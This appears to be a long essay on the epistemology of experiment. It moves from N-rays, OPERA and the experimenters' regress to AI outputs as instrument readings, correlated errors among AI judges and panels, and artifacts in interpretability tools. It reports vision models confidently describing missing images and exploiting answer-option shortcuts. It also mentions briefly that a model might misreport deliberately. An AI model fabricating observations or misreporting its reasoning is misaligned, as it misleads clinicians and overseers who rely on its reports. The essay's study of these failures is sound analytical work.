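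The pattern of the results is a better check on an instrument when the observer cannot have known the pattern in advance. A poor telescope might have shown Galileo false spots of light near Jupiter, but not spots that eclipsed one another and obeyed Kepler's third law, which relates a moon's distance from its planet to the time it takes to orbit. Kepler published that law in 1619, nine years after Galileo first saw the moons, so Galileo could not have been drawing what it predicted. Blondlot's wavelengths also formed a consistent pattern, but he knew where each bright position ought to be.

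Agreement with theory can also support a result. Theory predicted a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c² for the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, and two experiments measured about 81 and 80. Shechtman's pattern would have failed this check in 1982. Franklin's view allows for such cases because he offers the strategies as good reasons for belief, not as rules, and says that a result may satisfy several of them and still be wrong.

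His list is therefore a fair description of how scientists argue, but the number of strategies a result satisfies is a poor guide to whether it is true. OPERA's physicists had applied many of them. It is more useful to ask whether each check would have come out differently if a particular artifact had been present. The blind analysis and the large number of neutrinos would have looked the same with or without a loose fibre.

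### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins doubts that strategies like Franklin's can break the experimenters' regress. A good detector finds the effect if it exists, but whether it exists is what scientists are disputing. He thinks the scientific community ends the regress by negotiation, influenced by careers, social ties and what people hope to work on next.

Collins's main example is Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found nothing, but Collins argues that they were not true copies of Weber's, so Weber could reasonably dismiss them. He thinks testing a detector with an artificial pulse does not help, because someone must first assume that the pulse resembles a gravitational wave.

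Franklin replies that physicists had good reasons to prefer Weber's critics. The critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They also tried Weber's analysis method on their own data and still found nothing, and they searched for longer pulses in case the waves had a different form. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the search for gravitational waves is not typical, since in most experiments the test signal is an adequate substitute for the real one.

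The regress is easy to see in the N-ray affair, where Blondlot's side judged an observer's eye good if it could see N-rays. Wood avoided this circular reasoning by asking observers Blondlot trusted a question whose answer he already knew, so he did not have to assume that N-rays were unreal.

OPERA could have led to the same kind of argument. Physicists were quick to believe ICARUS's seven neutrinos over OPERA's twenty from the same short-pulse run, surely in part because ICARUS gave the answer they expected. Collins is right that scientists often judge a detector by its result. But physicists could avoid that argument by using muons, which everyone agreed existed and which both OPERA and LVD could time. Comparing the two detectors' muon times revealed a fault in OPERA's clock, whatever the speed of neutrinos was. This supports Franklin's view of calibration, at least where scientists can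 find an undisputed signal that tests the doubtful part of the apparatus.

Physicists' preferences about what to work on also don't easily explain why they abandoned the OPERA result. It inspired more than 200 papers in six months, and Amelino-Camelia says that even a tiny chance of contributing to a major discovery was attractive.

Collins's account is stronger as a description of which claims get a hearing. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university professor attacking the standard design of their detectors. The physicists chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Scientists need such shortcuts because they have too much to read, but a journal editor also used one when he rejected Shechtman's paper without review.

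### Interventions that misled

The short-pulse test shows how a well-designed intervention can increase confidence in a false result. The 60-nanosecond discrepancy should have disappeared if the statistical method was at fault, but remained if the neutrinos really were faster than light or the clock was wrong. The test could therefore rule out a statistical error but could not distinguish between the other two explanations.

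An intervention can also change more than the experimenter intends, as when Blondlot wetted his screen with salt water or microscopists fixed bacteria with osmium.

Experimenters create a further danger if they adjust a device until it gives an answer they can accept. The sociologist Andrew Pickering thinks experiments normally succeed this way, and he cites Morpurgo's search for free quarks. In Pickering's view, Morpurgo stopped adjusting his plates once the charges fitted one of the two theories he was prepared to accept. Franklin answers that Morpurgo was checking his apparatus against a known result. That is a good defence of the adjustment, but a weaker one of the conclusion that there were no free quarks, unless Morpurgo could also show that the adjusted apparatus would have registered a charge of a third of a unit if one had been there.

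## Can an AI output be treated as an instrument reading?

When a radiologist shows a chest X-ray to an AI model and gets the answer "pneumonia", the answer looks like an instrument reading because it is a report about the world obtained through a device. Philosophers disagree about whether people may rely on it for the same reasons they rely on a thermometer. A more practical question is whether the answer depends on the X-ray at all.

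### Neither a thermometer nor an expert

The philosophers' dispute is about deep learning, in which a program adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules the finished model follows, and people usually cannot work them out from the numbers. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but not in any of the familiar ways.

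He thinks a good record is not enough. Developers test a model on examples they kept out of its training, but training can produce many models that do equally well on the test and then behave differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also much more common than under a bell curve, so even a large test may leave out important ones.

Duede then distinguishes instruments that work through a physical process from those that carry out a procedure. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a charge. People can rely on such a device before they understand it, because the process works whether or not anyone can explain it. A computer simulation carries out a procedure, and its users need reasons to think that the procedure suits the problem. A deep learning model also carries out a procedure, but nobody can state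 the principles behind it, so nobody can judge them.

The comparison with experts fails for a similar reason. A physicist may accept a theorem without following the proof, but only because some mathematician has checked it. Even if a model has reasons for its output, nobody can check them in the same way. Duede concludes that relying on deep learning needs a new kind of justification.

His distinction between physical and procedural instruments is less sharp than his argument needs. An X-ray model is a mathematical function, but a physical process produces its input. If the image changes with the patient's lungs and the answer changes with the image, then the answer depends causally on the lungs. However, we cannot assume that a trained model's answer changes with the image. The mercury in a thermometer always responds to the air, but a model can give a typical answer whatever the image shows,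 much like reporting the usual temperature for the time of year.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, calls these models learned measurement instruments. The makers of an ordinary instrument fix the relation between the quantity and the reading in advance, then calibrate the instrument. In a learned instrument, the relation comes partly from the training data, so two models can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Scientists who use the models often have no access to those data.

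### Who answers for an opaque model?

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) focuses more on the people around the instrument. Scientists constantly use work they cannot check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust the colleagues who take responsibility for that work. A biologist who does not understand a microscope trusts the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that deep learning breaks this chain of trust because the models are opaque to their developers too. One of her examples is a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster, for reasons that are still not entirely clear.

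Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that tested reliability is enough. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Ortmann thinks scientists may rely on it if experiments have shown that it is reliable for their purpose and they can trust the researchers who ran those experiments. Those researchers are still responsible for the tests, but not for the model's inner workings.

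AlphaFold2 suits this argument because it passed an unusually good test. Every two years since 1994, teams have predicted protein structures in a double-blind trial called CASP. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem for single protein chains at the 2020 trial, often with accuracy comparable to experiments. Scientists also use many AlphaFold predictions that nobody has checked individually. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2025) argues that even these can count as scientific knowledge if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

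Ortmann's reply is convincing for AlphaFold2, but it does not justify trusting a model that has not faced a comparable test. It also leaves part of Koskinen's objection unanswered. She argues that nobody can take fully informed responsibility for value judgements hidden inside an opaque system, such as whether missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. Even without understanding the model, developers can at least measure how often each kind of error occurs and choose a balance between them.

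### Errors that an average hides

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to relying on tested accuracy because a terrible error may be too rare to affect the average. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* uses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit format in which the software tried to store it. The rocket left its course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

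A short calculation shows how easily a test can miss such errors. Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake in one case out of 1,000. The chance that a test of 300 cases contains no such mistake is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

Even a test of 3,000 cases would miss the problem about 5 per cent of the time. If hospitals then used the model on a million patients, they could expect about 1,000 disastrous mistakes.

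Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people can justifiably trust a program's outputs if a reliable process produces them. Evidence of reliability includes a record of accurate results, sound scientific methods and scrutiny by experts. He accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem, but argues that one grave error need not end all trust in a program. If a face-recognition system starts to fail because people are wearing masks, its users can suspend their trust until the original conditions return or someone adapts the program. If an error does not recur when they rerun the program under the same conditions, it may have been a random fault.

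Sometimes the evidence for trusting a program was the wrong kind from the start. Durán mentions a neural network whose developers said it could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. They had matched facial features across two sets of photographs and had no theory of crime to support the result. He says users in such a case must adopt a better standard of reliability, even if the accuracy figure is correct.

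These rules are mostly for responding to errors that people have already noticed, and Durán admits that they will probably not cover every case. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, a problem nobody had thought to test for. Durán relies on debate and on experts who cross-check important outputs to cover such gaps. Grote and colleagues point out that this approach assumes a field has settled standards for using the model, when the arrival of AI may have unsettled them.

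### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A record of correct answers can also mislead even when no rare disaster is involved, because the model may have relied on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly on a test without using the evidence it is supposed to use. Durán describes a well-known case in which a model meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background. Grote and colleagues mention models that classified diseases using annotations in the margins of medical images.

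Some early models for reading X-rays, which took only an image and returned a diagnosis, had the same fault. Their shortcuts came from how and where the image was made. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) recall that these models could recognise marks left by the scanner, or signs of how the image was taken that were associated with a disease's prevalence.

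Suppose that 90 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 per cent of those from another. A model that recognised only the hospital could answer "pneumonia" for every image from the first and "healthy" for every image from the second, and be right nine times out of ten. It would do just as well on new patients from the same two hospitals, so testing it on held-back images would not expose the fault. Testing it at a third hospital probably would. So would checking its answers at each hospital separately, because all patients at the same hospital would get the same answer.

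### Withholding the image

Newer multimodal models accept text as well as images, so a model may take another shortcut and find the answer in the wording of the question. Researchers can check for this by removing the image and seeing whether the answers get worse, much as Wood checked Blondlot's readings by removing the prism.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models with and without the images on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question came with a short case history and at least one image. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 81 to 68 per cent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and only from 87 to 83 per cent on questions from *JAMA*. A doctor could also answer some of these questions from the case history, so scoring well without the images is not necessarily a fault.

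They therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 66 per cent with the images and 38 per cent without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. GPT-4o scored only 3 per cent without the images because it usually refused to answer, which was more sensible.

GPT-5 had scored above chance without the images, apparently in part because the wrong options gave it clues to the right one. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, the model's score without images dropped to 20 per cent, the level of guessing. Its score with images rose to 91 per cent.

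In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages, and some included car number plates. When repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it found nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

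They also ran four models on six standard tests with and without images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. That figure includes lucky guesses, so the result is less bad than it sounds. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80 per cent with the images could guess at random without them and still keep more than 60 per cent of its accuracy.

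Their clearest result, which does not have this weakness, came from a small language model that cannot process images. They trained it on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The wording of the test evidently contained enough clues for a model to do very well without seeing the X-rays.

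Two models can score almost the same on a test with images and very differently without them. *PathoJev* (2026) reports that two versions of a model for examining tissue samples scored 94.6 and 95.1 per cent on the same test. Without the images, the smaller version scored 62.1 per cent and the larger one 86.2.

### How close is this to removing the prism?

Wood's test worked because the observers did not know that the prism was gone. Whether an AI model is told that an image is missing also seems to matter. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three tests they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. A researcher who tells a model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well it can do without one.

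Wood's test was in one respect more conclusive than testing a model without the image. Blondlot's observers had no legitimate way to find the bright positions without a prism, whereas the text of a medical question can contain real evidence. And a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it's provided. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model given an image relied on it.

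Changing the image is a better test of this than removing it. Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83 to 52 per cent. They took this as a sign of brittle reasoning, although they accept that the new images may have been harder. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its earlier answers and scored at most about 17 per cent, because every answer that had been right was now wrong.

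Lotfinia and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test, with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray. In one swap, the new patient had the same diagnosis on the point in question, so a correct answer should have stayed the same. In the other, the diagnosis was the opposite, so the answer should have changed.

| System | Correct answers that changed when the diagnosis was the same (%) | Correct answers that changed when the diagnosis was the opposite (%) |
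|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (receives only the image) | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A perfect system would have 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. The other four systems used the image, but they kept about half their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

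In one group of questions, every patient had the condition named, so always answering yes would have scored 100 per cent. A model that received no images scored 91.8 per cent on these questions, beating the best multimodal system. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the AI systems scored between 50 and 73.

The study also shows why removing the image can be a misleading test of whether a model uses it. The swaps show that Qwen did use the images, yet with no X-ray it still gave 64 per cent of the answers it had got right before. Without an image, Gemma refused to answer any question about whether a condition was present. When the researchers showed it a photograph of a cat, it usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest". Yet with another patient's X-ray, it still often gave the wrong answer.

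Even swapping the X-ray does not show which part of the image a model used, because a model that relied on scanner marks would also change some of its answers. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the problem. This changed between 17 and 34 per cent of the correct answers from the three multimodal models that used the image, and covering an area of the same size elsewhere changed fewer. For RAD-DINO, the most accurate system on the questions it could answer, covering the marked area changed only 6 per cent. The test does not establish whether RAD-DINO used genuine signs of disease in other parts of the X-ray or a shortcut.

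### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train models. Training lowers a score called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They show that the best possible model that ignores the image differs from the best possible model that uses it by:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

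H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains once the model has the information after the bar. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the image is left with 1 bit of uncertainty per question if half the answers are yes, but only about 0.29 bits if 95 per cent are. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less training rewards a model for using the image.

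Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't teach a model to refuse. Ahmed and colleagues added examples in which the image was blank or wrong and the correct response was to say so. They tried the method on ten models, some of them more than once. Before the extra training, the models produced mirages for 45 to 88 per cent of the blank or wrong images, and afterwards for 3 to 18 per cent. But one model, across four training runs, wrongly refused to answer roughly 4 to 25 per cent of the questions that came with the right image.

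Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. People find these cases hard too, and two human judges disagreed about 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 cases with a blank image. A hospital would also be least likely to notice this mistake, because the answer would refer to a real X-ray and might describe it accurately.

### Where the comparison breaks down

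Unlike a thermometer, an AI model can explain its own reading, and a fluent explanation can make a bad reading more convincing. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real and missing images. A checker who knows what the image contains can better tell them apart. *OpenMedReason* (2026) gave five models blank images and graded their reasoning against a checklist for each case. Accuracy fell by roughly 25 per cent, while reasoning scores fell by 30 to 51 per cent.

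People can also ask a model how it reached an answer, or how sure it is. The reply is another output from the same model, so it needs testing too. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems that used the image were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked area than in correct answers that did not. Unlike a thermometer, a model might even misreport deliberately.

Unlike the height of a mercury column, the output also depends on how someone words the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the kind of instructions researchers commonly use in tests raised the mirage rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. Merely mentioning the test's name improved the models' scores.

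In these respects an AI model is more like Blondlot than his prism, because his judgement of a faint light depended on what he expected to see. The definition of an instrument reading includes the observer's judgement, so an AI output can still count as one. But people should check it as they would an observer as well as a device, by hiding the expected answer and changing the evidence without warning. These checks are much easier with a model. Blondlot and his assistant blamed fatigue after three trials with the prism, whereas Lotfinia and colleagues could ask each system thousands of questions and repeat them with up to nine versions of the same X-ray.

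## Does agreement between AI models count as independent confirmation?

People often check one AI model's answer by asking another. According to Thomson Reuters, the search company Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026, which sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini and uses a fourth model to merge the answers. Companies also use AI models to grade other models' work, because models are cheaper and faster than human experts.

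Both practices assume that a second model is likely to be right where the first is wrong. If the two make the same mistake, they agree and nobody sees a reason to look further. The laboratories that made polywater likewise agreed because following the same recipe had contaminated their samples in the same way.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge a large set of false claims and wrongly accept proportions p₁ and p₂ of them. If their errors were independent, both would accept a given claim with probability p₁p₂. The covariance of their errors is the difference between the real rate and this one:

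covariance = P(both accept) − p₁p₂

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two models' errors. A model either makes an error on a claim or does not, so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls the rate at which two models both accept a false claim "false agreement". In its example, one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. If the more accurate model errs only where the other does too, both accept 5 per cent, and comparing their answers catches none of the more accurate model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5 per cent, and the comparison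 catches about half of those mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used five sets of claims, including simple facts and popular misconceptions. For each claim, they recorded the model's output, which was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

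The models tended to accept claims too readily, so the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. On average, both models in a pair then accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims when judged by their outputs and 9.1 per cent when judged by their probes. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy. The part expected if the models' errors were independent, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. Even with probes, the second model disagreed with only about two-fifths of the better one's mistakes.

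### Choosing a model from another family

Pairing models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, is a natural precaution. In the probe results, this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula helps explain why the gain is so small. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of false claims, with 4 points coming from the p₁p₂ term and 5.8 from the correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2 per cent, and even a correlation of zero would leave 4 per cent. Cutting both error rates to 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces the total to 6.8 per cent.

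The slight rise with the other probe reflects which models were in the mixed pairs. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement was 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, a far wider gap than that between same-family and mixed pairs. Anyone choosing one model to check another will therefore learn more from testing that pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

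### Accurate models with similar mistakes

More accurate AI models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Errors were more similar among more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for models that came from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

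Not all of this agreement comes from shared misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so 33 per cent is a low baseline. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase agreement, because good models would choose the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation in forecasting. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro suggests that the errors are correlated because the models learned from overlapping internet text, received similar training from human feedback and have similar designs.

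The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who always said about 50 per cent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. An AI judge without an answer key will pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' example, a large Qwen model graded written answers from a small Qwen model and from Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71 per cent of the small Qwen's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama's, although on a multiple-choice version with known answers the small Qwen had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51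 per cent.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Adding more judges helps much less than you would expect from their number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

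The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli used a formula from survey research that gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as reliable as that of k correlated ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, which would be expected less than once if they were independent. Asking them to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's worth, to 1.94 votes.

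Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so judges who disagreed with the majority were not always wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4 and 5.8 votes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues also tried a majority vote of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The table compares their result with Kohli's.

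| Task | Models | Majority vote (% correct) | Best single model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| More plausible of two explanations | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Better of two AI responses | 9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

For 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Differences in ability must have contributed too, because a majority of mediocre models can outvote a good one. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who could not tell which model was best.

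Asking the same model repeatedly gives even weaker confirmation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of copies of one model on rough numerical estimates and reported that 30 copies were typically worth between 1.1 and 1.3 independent estimates. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to each of a set of hard science questions. When at least 80 per cent of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

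### When agreement is still evidence

Agreement between AI models is useful evidence, but weaker than it looks. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when they disagreed. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time when unanimous. A split panel is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but a unanimous verdict still needs checking if a mistake would have serious consequences.

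Agreement means more when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different families solve problems separately, without seeing one another's work. The chance that they all give the same wrong answer is:

P(all wrong) × sᴹ

Here M is the number of models and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose three models all fail on the same 10 per cent of problems. If s is 0.5, all three give the most popular wrong answer on 1.25 per cent of all problems, but if s is 0.1, they do so on only 0.01 per cent.

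In Liu's tests, the models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 competition problems whose answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999. On multiple-choice questions, they all gave the same wrong answer to 3 per cent of a graduate science set and 14.3 per cent of a broad knowledge set. Liu attributes the 14.3 per cent to the format, saying that its ten options force wrong answers to coincide. This seems doubtful, because the science questions had only four options, which should make wrong answers coincide more often, yet their rate was much lower. Shared misconceptions or faults in the answer key are more likely causes.

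*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that low correlation between pairs of models does not guarantee that a larger group is safe. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three fail together a quarter of the time if the number of wrong models is always odd, but never if it is always even. These two cases look identical when the models are compared only in pairs.

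Chen also reports that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), about twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. But Liu found that an older model, given 12 attempts at each problem in the same collection, answered 98.6 per cent of them correctly at least once. Some of Chen's shared failures are therefore probably faults in the grading program, an instrument that all 67 models shared.

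Independence also depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks. In Kohli's panel, the Claude and Gemini models had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. The versions and the ways of measuring error may have differed, but nobody could predict either result from the other.

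Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose a more varied panel without an answer key. They took pairs of models' responses to everyday prompts and compressed them together, as one would compress computer files. Responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved measures how similarly the models write. Under a majority vote, five-model panels chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the errors.

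### Checks that fail for other reasons

A check on a model is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from the model's. For instance, if a model predicts a protein's structure, a laboratory can determine the structure by experiment. A bad sample or a faulty detector could mislead the laboratory, but those faults have nothing to do with the model's training data.

In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, no matter how persuasive the proof sounds or how many models endorse it. The formal statement being proved may still differ from what people meant, so someone has to read that statement.

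The best way to check a claim about a document is to read the document. Manrique and colleagues examined 5,140 legal citations from the 15 models and found that only 53.2 per cent were correct. Another 45.2 per cent referred to a real law or ruling that did not support the claim, and 1.6 per cent referred to one that did not exist. Checking only that the source exists would therefore miss nearly all the bad citations.

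*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to settle the contents of invented business records, such as whether a software feature was switched on. The researchers had chosen the correct values at random, so the models could not know them from training, and discussion could not replace checking the original records. To correct an error, a program read the original record and entered its value directly, without asking any model to approve it.

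When no such source is available, people can at least look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, and people can detect it without an answer key. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the error stays hidden. On three of the four sets of claims they tested this way, the method caught 5 to 39 per cent of the errors that the probes shared.

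A check on AI models may also depend on AI models itself, which is easy to overlook. Kohli used an older test of AI judges because the newer version based some of its "correct" answers on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. The panel included models from both families, so the newer test would have given them credit for repeating mistakes that GPT-4o and Claude shared.

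## Can the tools used to inspect AI models show structure that is not there?

Researchers can look inside a model instead of comparing its answers with those of other models. Like other instruments, the tools they use can produce artifacts. Neuroscientists had already faced this problem with brain scanners, and their best-known demonstration of it was a scan of a dead fish.

### The salmon in the scanner

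In June 2009 the psychologist Craig Bennett and his colleagues presented a poster at the Human Brain Mapping conference about a salmon they had put in a brain scanner. They had bought the fish dead at a market and scanned it an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. During the scan they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The analysis found a small active region in the salmon's brain.

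The scanner used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and a computer tests each voxel for a difference between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest. Bennett's team set the threshold so that chance alone would flag a voxel one time in 1,000. That sounds strict, but Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the number of voxels in a typical scan at 130,000. The expected number of false alarms is therefore:

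130,000 × 0.001 = 130

The team counted only groups of at least three neighbouring voxels, which removes most of these. But neighbouring voxels often share the same noise, so small groups can still appear by chance. Bennett had expected some false alarms, but in a blog post quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), he wrote that he was surprised to find three of them together along the midline of the brain. That location made the false reading more convincing, because a real one might appear there.

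Researchers can prevent this by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk for the whole scan by the number of voxels. If that risk is 5 per cent, each voxel has to pass a threshold of about 0.0000004. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that no active regions remained when Bennett's team reanalysed the salmon with a statistical correction. Most researchers already made such corrections, and Bennett wanted to persuade the minority who did not.

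The scan was a null test because the salmon was dead and could not respond to the photographs. Any apparent brain activity had to come from the procedure.

### Three tools for looking inside a model

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its activations.

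A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered to the output. A common method for pictures calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most influential pixels. If a model labels a picture "dog" and the map highlights the dog, people tend to conclude that the model recognised the dog.

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Gorbett and colleagues used to compare models, tests for a chosen piece of information using only a model's activations, not the model's input. If a probe for truth correctly labels new sentences as true or false, researchers often infer that the model represents truth, as Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

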